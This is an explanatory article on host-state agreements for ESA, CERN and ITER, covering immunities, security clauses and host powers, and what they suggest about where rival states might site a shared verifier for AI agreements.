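# Host-state agreements for international technical facilities, and where rivals could site a shared verifier

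## What is a host-state agreement, and why does a shared facility need one?

A host-state agreement, which lawyers more often call a headquarters agreement or seat agreement, is a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it has its seat or a facility. The treaty sets the organisation's legal status there. Le Gleut (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, defines the term in much the same way and emphasises the privileges and immunities that the host grants. Such agreements exist for CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, and for ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France.

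A shared facility needs a host-state agreement because, even if many states pay for it, it stands on the soil of one, and that state's law applies there unless the state agrees otherwise. Police with a warrant can search the building. A judge can hear a contractor's claim and order a bank to freeze the facility's account. An inspector can close a hall, the immigration office decides which foreign scientists may come to work, and the tax authority can take a share of the money other governments sent. The European Space Agency (ESA), for instance, has 23 member states and its headquarters in Paris. The *Étude d'impact*, the French foreign ministry's study of its agreement with the agency, puts ESA's 2023 budget at about €7.68 billion. Most of that money does not come from France, but without special rules France could tax the agency's spending and French judges would settle its disputes.

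None of this requires bad faith on the host's part, but the other members have to plan for bad faith too. The ITER Organization's *Independence*, a statement of the reactor's legal position, gives the purpose of the organization's immunities as "avoiding any means of pressure or control from a Member or Government".

### The basic terms

The same few legal terms appear in almost every host-state agreement. ESA's *Convention-Annex I*, the part of the agency's founding treaty on its legal protection, has an example of each.

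| Term | Meaning | Example from ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | The capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name | ESA can sign contracts, own land and go to court |
| Inviolability | Host officials may not enter premises, or read or seize archives, without the organisation's consent | Police may not search ESA's offices for documents unless the agency agrees |
| Immunity from jurisdiction | Protection from suit or trial in national courts | A supplier with an unpaid invoice goes to arbitration, not to a Paris court |
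| Immunity from execution | Protection of property and funds from seizure, including seizure to enforce a judgment | A court may not seize ESA's test equipment as security for a claim |
| Functional immunity | Immunity that covers only acts done as part of official duties | An engineer is immune for a technical report she signs, but not for a traffic offence |
| Waiver | A decision by the competent body to give up an immunity in a particular case | ESA's Council can allow a court to hear a case against the agency |
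| Security clause | A provision that lets the host protect its own security despite the immunities it granted | Every ESA member keeps the right to take precautionary measures for its security |

An international organisation's immunity from suit is separate from its immunity from execution, so a court may have the power to hear a case against it but not to seize its assets to enforce the judgment. Under the convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations (1946), which became the model for many later texts, the organisation can waive its immunity from suit, but that waiver never extends to measures of execution. ESA's members accepted narrower protection. A third party can sue the agency over a car accident, a creditor can enforce certain arbitration awards against it, and a court can attach the salary it owes to an employee.

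The organisation, not the host state, decides whether to waive immunity. At ESA, the Council decides for the agency and its director general, and the director general decides for the staff. Both must waive immunity where it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. A French prosecutor can request a waiver and cite that duty, but cannot decide whether the waiver would harm the agency's interests.

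The one-sentence security clause matters because the ESA annex makes the inviolability of buildings expressly "without prejudice" to it. A government that wanted to enter on security grounds could therefore cite the text itself in support. The United Nations convention has no equivalent clause, and it protects property from interference of every kind, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action".

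### Four layers of law

These protections usually sit in four layers. The founding treaty creates the organisation and may cover its immunities in a single sentence, as ITER's does by granting those "necessary for the exercise of its functions". A general agreement on privileges and immunities, either a separate treaty or an annex, spells them out. It binds every state that joins it, whether or not that state hosts anything, which matters because staff, equipment and documents cross borders. The headquarters agreement covers one host and its particular sites, including details such as fences, permits and number plates. National law gives all these protections effect in the host's own courts and offices.

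For ESA in France, the layers are the 1975 convention, its Annex I, a 2023 agreement and a French statute. According to the Ministère de l'Europe et des affaires étrangères, the government needed parliament's authorisation before it could approve the agreement because the agreement departs from ordinary criminal and tax law, subjects the French constitution reserves for legislation.

UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988), a reference work on international bodies, notes that governments have often used the 1946 convention and a 1947 convention for the UN's specialised agencies as models when a new organisation sets up its headquarters. Smaller bodies in particular have relied on them.

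### Functional necessity and the people it leaves out

Under the standard theory, functional necessity, an organisation should have as much immunity as its work requires. The UN Charter uses this test, and the preamble of the 1946 convention repeats it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Reimagining International Organisations* describes the reasoning as follows. States appoint an organisation as their agent for a specific task, and because the task is legitimate or even good, the agent needs protection from interference while doing it. The post observes that this reasoning tends to produce a bias in the organisation's favour.

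The preamble of the 1946 convention, for example, refers to what is necessary, and its second section gives the United Nations immunity from "every form of legal process". Immunity that broad may have been necessary in 1946, but the necessity test gives no way to tell, and the United Nations decides whether to waive its own immunity.

The main objection is that people harmed by the organisation have little recourse. Suppose coolant from an international laboratory contaminates a neighbour's well. Under ESA's annex, a company with a written contract can go to arbitration and an employee can use an internal grievance procedure, but neither option is open to the neighbour. She cannot take a dispute over damage to an international tribunal herself, as a member state can, so she must persuade a government to adopt her claim or hope that the Council waives immunity. Suing the host state is also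 unpromising, because in the 2023 agreement France disclaims responsibility for what the agency does on its territory, and the agency must hold France harmless if a third party sues.

International law still binds an organisation that has immunity, but its victims have no court in which to bring a claim. Bradlow (2017), in *Using a Shield as a Sword*, cites the International Court of Justice's 1980 opinion that general international law binds international organisations as it binds other subjects of that law. He argues that the operations of the UN, the World Bank Group and the International Monetary Fund have changed since states first granted them immunity, and concludes that the doctrine is no longer appropriate without adaptation. Klabbers, in *Schermers' Dilemma*, finds the same weakness in functionalist theory. Henry Schermers, arguably the leading functionalist lawyer of the post-war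 period, was devoted to human rights, but his functionalism provided no way to determine whether organisations could be responsible for violating them.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, adopted draft guidelines on disputes involving international organisations on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) reports that some members of the drafting committee wanted to say that states "shall" respect immunity and others preferred "should", so they compromised on "is to be respected". In return, organisations with immunity are to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes with private parties, and judicial settlement or "reasonable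 alternative means", such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal, should be more widely accessible. The committee took the phrase "reasonable alternative means" partly from European human rights case law, where some courts have made immunity depend on such means. It did not want to imply any duty to waive immunity, and it left to a commentary the question of whether customary law requires immunity at all.

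The objection seems at least partly answerable for a technical facility. Neighbours and contractors need a tribunal that can award them money, but they do not usually need the host's police to be able to open the archive, which is what the other members most want to protect.

### A standard text: France and ESA, 2023

ESA worked in Paris for decades without a headquarters agreement. France held that a further treaty would add nothing to Annex I. In 2016, while planning to move its headquarters, the agency asked for terms like those France gave UNESCO, the OECD and Interpol. It sent a draft in July 2017. The talks then stalled for years over whether France could count the agency's tax-free salaries when setting the tax rate on a household's other income. France gave way, and the parties signed the agreement on 22 March 2023.

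France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale, received the bill to approve the agreement (*Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord*, 2025) on 2 December 2025 and adopted it on 20 January 2026. The Sénat passed it unchanged on 15 April 2026. The agreement takes effect once France and the agency exchange their instruments of ratification or approval.

France was the last of ESA's European site hosts to sign such a treaty, and Le Gleut concedes that the legal stakes were largely formal, since most of the content already applied. The foreign ministry describes the provisions as standard. The additions are practical: exemption from value added tax, work rights for spouses, a fuller definition of archives, and a consultation committee. Jolly (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, the lower house's report on the bill, states France's own interest in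 agreeing more plainly than hosts usually do, calling the headquarters' presence an important lever for France's influence over the agency's governance.

The spaceport in French Guiana is an exception, because a separate agreement takes precedence there. Jolly explains that France owns the site, that ESA's use of it is not exclusive, and that the drafters wanted to make sure nobody could read the articles on exclusive use and inviolability as changing this. ESA must also follow French safety and security rules there. Its Paris offices therefore have stronger legal protection than the spaceport.

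### The four powers of a host

Leverage here means the ability to change what a facility or its members do by harming them or threatening to. A host state can get leverage from four powers: to enter the facility and read what is kept there, to stop its work, to keep people out, and to end the arrangement. The Assemblée nationale's *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l'Agence spatiale européenne* (2023), the full text of France's agreement with the European Space Agency, limits all four powers, some much more than others.

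France gave up most of its power to enter the agency's premises and read its archives. French officials need permission from the director general or a delegate to enter, even if French law gives them a right of entry elsewhere. They may presume permission in a fire or another emergency that calls for immediate protective measures, but must leave at once if the agency tells them to. The archives include computer data and storage media, and the information they contain, wherever they are and whoever holds them. The security clause in Annex I and the agency's duty to cooperate with the police and labour inspectors counterbalance these protections.

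France made a much weaker promise not to disrupt the agency's work. It must issue the permits the agency needs, free of charge and without delay, and do all it can to help the sites run well. But it promises only to try to avoid measures that would hinder the agency. If it feels compelled to take a decision that could interfere, it must first consult the agency through a joint committee, which the French foreign ministry chairs, but it does not need the agency's consent. No article specifically guarantees the supply of electricity, and that omission would matter much more for a building full of computers than for an office.

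Staff and their families, representatives of member states, experts, trainees and official guests may enter France freely, except for reasons of public order (*ordre public*). Another article promises free entry to experts and representatives without repeating that exception, and a lawyer could argue that either article governs. French rules also set the time for processing visas, so visas could be delayed even where refusal would be hard to justify.

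France's agreement with ESA limits its power to end the arrangement more tightly than its other powers. The agreement lasts as long as ESA uses any site in the country, and France cannot cancel it while remaining a party to the ESA convention. If France left the convention, it would have to negotiate a special agreement with ESA, and the existing protections would continue until those talks finished. If the talks produced no agreement, France would owe compensation for property ESA lost on French soil. Either side can take a dispute to arbitration, but a decision may come long after the damage.

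These terms suit partners who broadly trust one another, but a shared verifier for AI agreements would have to work between states that do not. It would be a facility, with its own staff, computers and software, that rivals jointly rely on to check whether each keeps its commitments, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. It might have to hold records of what each side's data centres had run, or a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), along with its own methods for detecting cheating. If the facility were in the United States, China would worry that American agencies could copy Chinese secrets or learn which violations the verifier could not detect. The US government could also cut the power before an unwelcome finding, refuse visas to the Chinese inspectors who understood the equipment, or close the facility when it no longer wanted to comply. If the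 facility were in China, the United States would have the same worries about the Chinese government. The host would also have to accept a facility on its territory where a rival's experts worked and the host's own police could not enter.

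## What did Switzerland and France grant CERN?

CERN's founding treaty gave it little protection. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) grants legal personality in every member state, but it leaves immunities to separate agreements, which are to contain "such privileges and immunities, if any, as they agree to be necessary". It places the seat at Geneva but preserves each member's right to apply its own laws on entry and residence, so under the treaty alone Swiss border officials could have turned away a CERN physicist. Nearly all of CERN's protection comes from its later agreements with its two hosts, Switzerland in 1955 and France from 1965.

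### The Swiss agreement of 1955

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, signed a headquarters agreement with CERN on 11 June 1955. The *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) opens by recognising CERN's international personality and its legal capacity in Switzerland. Article 2 grants the immunities that international organisations usually have, to the extent that their functions require, and later articles specify them.

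Article 3 makes CERN's land and premises inviolable. Swiss officials need the express consent of the director general or an authorised representative to enter. France's 2023 agreement with ESA lets officials presume consent in a fire, but the Swiss text has no such exception. Article 4 extends inviolability to the archives and any document CERN owns or holds, which would include papers lent by a member state.

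Under Article 6, CERN is immune from every form of legal action unless its Council, or someone the Council has chosen, formally waives that immunity. Its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by a public authority, wherever it is and whoever holds it. ESA's members allow accident victims to sue and creditors to enforce some arbitration awards, but the Swiss agreement has no such exceptions. Instead, Article 24 requires CERN to arrange a satisfactory way of settling contract and other private-law disputes. That duty would benefit a neighbour with a contaminated well, who has no forum under ESA's annex, although CERN chooses the forum.

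Article 11 forbids Switzerland to censor CERN's authenticated official communications, whatever the channel, but it does not mention interception. A delegation with secrets to protect would rely more on Article 14, which lets members' representatives use codes and receive documents by courier or in sealed bags.

Article 12 requires Switzerland to make it easy for members' representatives to enter, stay and leave, whatever its relations with the states that sent them. The same applies to CERN's staff and anyone CERN invites, of any nationality. Swiss immigration controls do not apply to these people. Article 12 has no public-order exception, unlike France's promise of free entry for ESA's visitors. A clause like Article 12 would be very valuable for a facility that rivals share, because an inspector's visa would not depend on relations between her government and the host.

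The privileges and immunities of CERN staff in Switzerland depend on rank and nationality. The director general and senior officials have the same status as senior staff of other international organisations there, but the Swiss government must approve the categories of official who qualify. All staff and experts have functional immunity, which covers what they say and write. Staff who are not Swiss pay no tax on their CERN salaries, owe no national service in Switzerland and, in an international crisis, can leave on the same terms as diplomats. Swiss staff remain liable for military service, except for a short list of people agreed between CERN and the government. If Switzerland mobilises, the director general can only ask for the call-up of other Swiss staff to be deferred. A host can therefore call up some of an organisation's staff who are its own citizens without breaching the organisation's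 immunities.

Under Article 22, these protections exist to let CERN function freely and to keep its staff independent. The director general has the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity if he considers that it obstructs justice and that waiving it would not harm CERN's interests. The Council decides whether to waive the director general's own immunity, and member states have a similar duty to waive the immunity of their delegates. As at ESA, the host can ask for a waiver but cannot grant one.

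### What Switzerland kept

Article 23 commits CERN to work with the Swiss authorities at all times to help justice run properly, see that people observe police regulations and prevent abuse of the immunities. CERN also regularly sends the Swiss foreign ministry a list of its staff and their families, with dates of birth, nationalities, Swiss residences and grades. This is harmless enough for a physics laboratory, but under the same rule the host of a shared verifier would receive a list of its rival's inspectors and their families.

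Article 26, the security clause, is Switzerland's broadest reservation. Nothing in the agreement affects the Federal Council's right to take all useful precautions for Swiss security, so this right overrides CERN's inviolability, immunity from seizure and free entry. When the Federal Council thinks it must use the clause, it has to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow, and the two sides then agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. But Switzerland does not need CERN's consent for the precaution itself, and in an emergency it could act before contacting CERN.

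CERN could take a dispute over such a precaution to arbitration. Article 28 provides for a three-member tribunal, which the parties were to set up as soon as the agreement took effect so that it would be in place before any dispute. Each side names one member, and those two choose the third, who presides. If they cannot agree, the president of the International Court of Justice chooses. Article 26 covers precautions that are useful, not just those the government deems useful, so the arbitrators would have some room to ask whether a measure served Swiss security. The agreement gives them no express power to suspend the measure while they decide, though they set their own procedure.

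Switzerland can also end its agreement with CERN. Either party may ask to revise it, and if the talks fail, Article 30 lets either party terminate it on two years' notice without alleging a breach. France has much less freedom at ESA, where it cannot cancel the headquarters agreement while it remains in the agency's founding convention. A Swiss exit would be awkward, because CERN's founding treaty would still place the seat at Geneva and require an agreement with the host. Two years is very little time to relocate a particle accelerator, but it might be enough to move an organisation whose main assets were records and computers.

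### How the site came to cross the border

CERN's first site was 40 hectares at Meyrin, on the French border, in the canton its founders had chosen. By 1963 European physicists were planning larger machines. Taittinger (1972) told the French Senate in a report that, for technical reasons, these could only be built on the French side. France leased CERN another 40 hectares there for a symbolic rent. On 13 September 1965 the parties signed the lease, a status agreement between France and CERN, and a treaty between the two host governments, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965).

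A CERN archive caption on Google Arts & Culture, *Signature France-CERN Conseil Juin 1972*, adds that people could reach the enclosed French land only from Switzerland. The convention prohibited most traffic through the French entrance and gave French officials on duty the right to enter through the Swiss gate. Switzerland controlled access to the new land, although French law applied there.

CERN's next accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), required far more space. France agreed to provide 411 hectares, and CERN asked Switzerland for 70. The machine would lie at an average depth of 40 metres. Because most of the new laboratory would be in France and have its own access from French territory, France and CERN revised their status agreement on 16 June 1972.

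The 1965 agreement with France protected CERN only on the land it leased, while the revised agreement applied throughout France. According to Taittinger, the drafters also wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss regime. CERN therefore received legal personality, immunity from suit, inviolable official correspondence, tax exemptions, and immunities for staff and delegates. It may also issue internal regulations for its whole site. Article XXII preserves France's right to take useful measures for its security, and CERN must cooperate to avoid harming that security. Taittinger does not mention any duty on France to consult CERN, whereas Switzerland must do so under Article 26.

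The French text limits inviolability to premises, enclosed land and underground installations. Switzerland obtained the same limit the following year through the *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973). The Swiss government proposed reading Article 3 of the 1955 agreement this way because of the new land and circumstances, and CERN accepted. The letters are formally an interpretation, but they narrowed the article, which had covered all of CERN's land. Swiss officials may now cross an unfenced field that CERN uses without its consent, but they need consent to enter the tunnel underneath.

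CERN does not own most of this ground outright. The *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* (1973), between the two governments, lists contracts of 1959 and 1969 under which the canton of Geneva provides land to build on, and leases of 1965 and 1972 from the French state. CERN needs Switzerland's agreement to transfer the 1965 French lease, and Switzerland may refuse only for an important reason. If CERN dissolved, Switzerland would be responsible for winding it up but would have to respect preferential rights that France kept under its lease and status agreement.

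### Whose law and whose police

Under the 1965 convention, each host state's laws apply on its own side of the border, except where its agreement with CERN provides otherwise, and each host's authorities act only on their own side. The two governments have added exceptions for cases where following the border would be impractical.

| Situation | Which state acts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | Switzerland on the Swiss part, France on the French part |
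| An offence on one side, with the suspect or evidence now on the other | In urgent cases, police from the side of the offence may cross, arrest and seize, then hand over to the local police |
| A French national commits an offence on the Swiss part, or a Swiss national on the French part | The offender's own state prosecutes under its own law |
| A contractor provides services on both sides | Labour rules of the side where CERN expects most of the work |
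| A fire or medical emergency | Rescue services of either state, at CERN's request or on their own initiative |

These rules determine which officers may act, but officers still need consent to enter, because the convention requires officers of both states to respect the rights that each host gave CERN. Under the 1973 letters between the governments, the cross-border police powers apply only to the older, connected site around Meyrin, not to the large area that France added for the SPS. CERN promised Switzerland in 1965 not to shelter anyone the courts were seeking.

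Rescue services have more freedom to enter. The Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres* (2018), a government bill with an impact study, explains that a three-party agreement of 2016 lets them enter in an emergency without CERN's prior authorisation. They seldom have to, because CERN's own fire and rescue service of 57 people handles almost every call. The fire service of the neighbouring French department comes about five times a year.

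Article V of the 1965 convention is more troubling for CERN. It provides that the competent civil or military authorities of each state take all the measures they judge necessary to protect that state's security. Depending on the circumstances, they may consult each other and CERN, but they don't have to. Switzerland's 1955 promise left it less freedom, because it had to contact CERN and its precautions had to be useful. CERN can reasonably argue that this promise still holds, because CERN is not a party to the convention and two states cannot reduce what they owe a third party by agreeing between themselves. But because it is not a party, CERN also cannot bring a claim under the convention, which leaves disputes to conciliation and arbitration between France and Switzerland.

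### Who controls radiation safety

France and Switzerland used to supervise radiation at CERN under separate agreements, although the accelerators crossed the border. CERN (2010) submitted a single three-party agreement to its Council on 16 September 2010, arguing that the facilities are technically one unit and need one set of rules. Approval required two-thirds of the member states. The parties signed the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010) on 15 November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011. It replaced a 1972 convention with France on radiation protection, a 2000 convention with France on the safety of the SPS and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and a 1993 agreement with Switzerland.

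CERN and the regulators had described the earlier legal position differently. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007), a set of slides from a CERN safety unit, stated that national laws did not apply to CERN, which had its own safety rules inspired by European directives or national laws. The French nuclear regulator's press release, *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (ASN, 2010), says that two national legal systems had applied until then. The 1965 convention supports the regulator's account of the law. But a regulator that needs consent to enter and cannot take the operator to court will find its law hard to enforce, so Roy's description may have been closer to what happened in practice.

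Under the 2010 agreement, CERN writes the safety rules, and the host states' authorities certify in writing that these rules give guarantees equivalent to those of their own national regulations. The authorities must take CERN's operating needs into account. They also certify the safety files for CERN's facilities and approve its methods for estimating how radiation affects workers, other people and the environment. The parties meet at least twice a year to do this. Because the rules must satisfy both national authorities, the stricter standard on any point is likely to prevail.

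The same authorities inspect CERN, though the agreement uses the milder word "visits". They propose dates and themes, and the annual programme needs CERN's agreement, but they can make extra visits if circumstances require. After a visit, they send CERN a letter that may contain observations and requests, and CERN must respond. The agreement does not give them the power to enforce a request with a fine or a closure order.

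The agreement also does not give the two governments an ordinary power to stop a machine. CERN has the primary responsibility for operation and safety. Article 10, however, preserves each government's right to take appropriate measures for its security, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". CERN's staff would still decide whether to turn off the beam. But the article gives a request as one example of a measure and does not exclude stronger ones, so a government whose request was refused could invoke the security clause in its own agreement with CERN. Disputes about interpretation go first to the president of CERN's Council and then, if necessary, to a single arbitrator, whose award would come long after a shutdown had taken effect.

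The hosts can also put pressure on CERN in less drastic ways. CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material and depends on them to dispose of its radioactive waste. A host could make CERN steadily harder to operate by delaying permits or refusing waste, without mentioning security, although refusing the waste would breach the agreement. Any of the three parties can withdraw from the agreement on three years' notice.

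### Protection outside the host states

For half a century, only the host states had granted CERN detailed immunities. CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*, an interview with the organisation's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explains why this was no longer enough. The LHC needed 1,232 dipole magnets, each with some twenty major components. More than twenty firms in about ten countries made and assembled these components, and the parts continually crossed European borders. This caused costly tax problems that customs privileges in Switzerland and France could not solve. Staff also telephoned CERN when officials held them up at border posts.

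CERN's Council approved a protocol in December 2003, and a signing ceremony followed in March 2004. Under the protocol, the then 18 other member states grant CERN protections similar to those the hosts had granted, including immunity from national courts, functional immunity for staff and exemption from immigration restrictions. CERN must provide other ways to settle disputes. Its staff can go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, and its contractors can go to independent experts whom the two sides appoint. The protocol took effect after the United Kingdom became the twelfth state to ratify it. Switzerland and France are not parties because their own agreements continue to apply.

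The protocol leaves the hosts' powers unchanged, but it stops other member states from taxing shipments or refusing work permits, as any of them could have done before. A verifier that sent inspectors and sealed equipment to data centres in several countries would need this kind of protection from the start. CERN managed without it for fifty years because most of its work happened on its own site.

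### Do two hosts weaken each other?

A second host can make a facility safer or more exposed, depending on whether each half can work without the other. Suppose each host has a 5% chance of trying to stop the facility in a given decade, and the two decide independently. If the facility needs both halves, the chance that at least one host stops it is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, nearly double the risk with one host. If either half could do the whole job, both hosts would have to act to stop it, and the chance falls to 0.05², or 0.25%. Real hosts do not decide independently. A radiation accident would alarm France and Switzerland together, while two rivals might each want to stop a verifier at different times.

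Switzerland and France can each stop work at CERN's ring-shaped accelerator, because it crosses their border and needs both halves to run. Either government can invoke its own security clause, and a measure on one side would halt the beam on both. Each can also block some construction. CERN may not build above ground across the border, or in a strip beside it, unless both governments make an exception, and both must approve any new surface road that links the two countries through the later sites.

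The power to keep people out is different, because the site now has entrances in both countries. In 1973 CERN linked its old and new land by a tunnel on French soil. Someone who comes in from France can walk into the Swiss part of the site, although this gives no right to go beyond the fence into the rest of Switzerland. A scientist refused at the Swiss border may therefore still be able to reach her laboratory. But under a separate *Echange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), on the use of the tunnel, CERN must give Swiss customs the names of users who lack Swiss papers, uniformed Swiss officers may cross the site to make spot checks, and CERN's guards must close the tunnel at once, even though it lies in France, if Switzerland asks them to in an emergency.

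Either host can disrupt CERN beyond its own territory by ending its agreement with the organization. If the Swiss or French agreement ends by notice, the convention between the two governments ends the same day, along with its rules on police and contractors across the site. But a second host also gives CERN somewhere to move its offices fairly easily, though it could not move the tunnels. The founding treaty lets two-thirds of the member states move the seat to the location of another CERN laboratory. In the 1970s the obvious candidate was the new laboratory, which stood mostly in France. Each state has one vote, and CERN had 22 members in 2018, according to the Sénat's bill, so the two hosts could not block a move by themselves.

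The two hosts also restrain each other in ways not written into the agreements. If Switzerland closed its half, it would also shut down a laboratory on French land, and France could retaliate in ways that a smaller, more distant member could not. This restraint works because both governments want CERN to run, and it would be weaker if one of them wanted it to fail.

Unlike an accelerator, a verifier could keep complete sets of computers and records in two countries, so that either site could keep running without the other. This would protect the work from a host that wants to stop it, but it would weaken secrecy, because a second government would have the chance to enter a building and read what is there.

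## What did France grant ITER, and what powers did it keep?

France gave ITER much the same immunities that CERN has, but it also requires ITER to obey French nuclear law. ITER needs a French licence, must admit French nuclear inspectors on their regular visits, and must stop if the French authorities lawfully order it to. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine gas at more than 100 million degrees so that hydrogen nuclei fuse. France kept these powers mainly because the fuel will include tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the fusion reactions will make the chamber itself radioactive.

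### Host Party and Host State

ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), has seven parties: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Article 1 names Euratom as the Host Party and France as the Host State, though France is not a party to the treaty. Euratom must provide the other members with a site that has power and water, and ITER's Council needs Euratom's agreement for any decision on safety, licensing or the environment. But ITER has to deal with French law, inspectors and police.

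This arrangement left it unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could commit France to the immunities, as Grammatico-Vidal explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*. French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law, so a creditor might have been able to sue ITER in France despite the treaty. France and ITER settled the question with a headquarters agreement, signed on 7 November 2007, which took effect on 9 April 2008 after parliament approved it. The *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains the full text and an annex on cooperation with the French authorities.

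The founding treaty requires all seven members to grant ITER the immunities it needs. A second treaty of the same date, *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* (ITER Organization), spells these out, but only six members signed it. The United States instead used a 1945 statute, now *22 U.S.C. § 288* (Counsel Stack), which gives an international organisation immunities once the president designates it by executive order. *Executive Order 13451* (Bush, 2007) designated ITER on 19 November 2007, just in time for the Council's first session, which the founding treaty did not allow until every member had put the immunities into effect.

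The U.S. Department of Energy's *President Bush Issues Executive Order Designating ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2007) describes the American immunities as "limited". A later president could also narrow or withdraw them with another order, which is easier than changing a treaty. The United States would still owe ITER the immunities in the founding treaty. If a shared verifier had inspectors or sealed equipment in American data centres, its other members would probably want the details of its immunities in the treaty itself.

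### What France granted

Pintat (2008), in a report to the French Senate, calls most clauses of the headquarters agreement standard. ITER has legal personality in France and can sign contracts, own property and go to court. It can also obtain licences, which few international organisations need to do.

Article 3 makes ITER's buildings, premises, archives and documents inviolable, wherever they are, but French law still applies on the site. Grammatico-Vidal notes that people who work there for contractors or for a member's own ITER agency have no immunity. These people make up most of the workforce. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), about 6,015 people worked on the site in 2025, and the organization directly employed 1,311 people at the end of that year.

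ITER is immune from suit and from execution, except in cases involving road accidents, arbitration awards and employees' debts. ESA's members accepted the same kinds of exception. Outside these exceptions, France may not requisition, confiscate, expropriate or sequester ITER's property. French authorities also may not impose provisional measures, such as a freezing order, unless ITER waives its immunity.

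People harmed in other ways have a promise of compensation but no clear way to enforce it. The founding treaty requires ITER to compensate for damage where the relevant law makes it liable, but says this does not waive its immunity. The Council must approve the details, and if the compensation exceeds ITER's budget and insurance, all seven members must agree before the budget can rise. The Paris Convention makes the operators of European nuclear plants pay for accidents without proof of fault, but Grammatico-Vidal explains that it covers only installations that use fissionable fuel, and ITER's fuel is hydrogen.

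ITER's staff have functional immunity, which does not cover traffic offences or damage they cause while driving. They are exempt from French work and residence permits only if they hold a special identity card from the French authorities, and the agreement sets no deadline for issuing it. France receives a list of all staff and their families at least once a year. Members' representatives have stronger protection while on ITER business: French police may not arrest them, immigration restrictions do not apply to them, and they may receive documents in sealed bags. Visiting researchers share the staff exemption from permits while they work for ITER. For experts, France promises only to do all it can to ease their entry and exit.

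France granted more than the six-party agreement required in two respects. The agreement allows each state to deny some of these privileges to its own nationals, but France granted nearly all of them to French staff, including exemption from military service. Switzerland can still call up most of CERN's Swiss staff. The six-party agreement gives the director-general the immunities of a diplomat of comparable rank. The headquarters agreement raises this to the status of a head of mission, in effect an ambassador, and extends it to the principal deputy. An ambassador's immunity from arrest and prosecution covers private conduct as well as official acts, so the French police could not pressure ITER by arresting its two most senior officials on an unrelated charge.

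### The French law ITER must follow

Under Article 14 of the founding treaty, ITER must observe French law on public and worker health and safety, nuclear safety, nuclear materials, radiation protection, licensing, the environment, and "protection from acts of malevolence", such as sabotage or theft. Article 12 of the treaty and Article 16 of the headquarters agreement both state that ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty.

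CERN writes its own rules, and its two host states certify that they are equivalent to national law. ITER follows the French rules directly. Grammatico-Vidal calls ITER the first major nuclear installation in France with an international organisation as its operator. CERN does not have that status. Not all fusion machines come under nuclear law. She notes that France regulated Tore Supra, an older tokamak next to ITER, as an industrial site, and that Britain did the same with its own large tokamak.

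Article 14 refers to French law in general, not to the law as it stood in 2006, so France can add to ITER's obligations by changing its own statutes, without a vote by the other members. A shared verifier would contain no tritium, so its members could agree to a much shorter list of host laws covering, say, fire, electrical and building safety. But if they copied Article 14's wording, a host could later pass a strict law on the safety or licensing of large computers and apply it to the verifier.

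The annex does make France pay for some legal changes. ITER is to build up a fund for dismantling the reactor, then hand the fund and the facility to France. If the expected cost of dismantling rises before the handover, ITER pays for any increase caused by changes to its design or schedule, while France pays for any caused by changes to its own rules on dismantling or waste, unless those changes follow international standards. This gives France a financial reason not to tighten those rules needlessly. No similar clause covers the much larger costs of building and running ITER.

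French law also affects factories in other member countries. ITER's members supply most of the parts, and ITER, as the nuclear operator, has to check that suppliers meet French requirements. In 2025, its safety inspectors visited firms in Italy, India and the United States to comply with a 2012 French ministerial order, and inspected Russia's ITER agency and a Russian supplier remotely. China, Russia and the United States have accepted an international body's checks on their suppliers under a host country's rules. A verifier's members might accept similar checks on its hardware.

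Neither the headquarters agreement nor the six-party agreement has a general security clause. France reserved the right to take useful measures for its security at CERN and has a similar right at ESA, but at ITER it has to rely on the fields listed in Article 14. This is better for the other members, because France cannot override ITER's inviolability just by citing national security. However, the list includes sabotage and theft, so a government worried about espionage could try to describe its concern as protection from malicious acts.

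### Who can get through the gate

ITER's inviolability means different things depending on who arrives at the gate and why.

France's nuclear regulator inspects ITER regularly under a programme that the French authorities and ITER's director-general agree on for each period. The programme sets a minimum and maximum number of inspections and can include unannounced visits. For nuclear safety, the agreement first set the range at five to ten a year. Under Article 3, the director-general counts as having consented to all of these inspections, so ITER has to let the inspectors in. The maximum only partly protects ITER from constant inspections, because visits do not count towards it if the authorities have found an anomaly. Consent then continues until both sides agree that ITER has fixed the problem.

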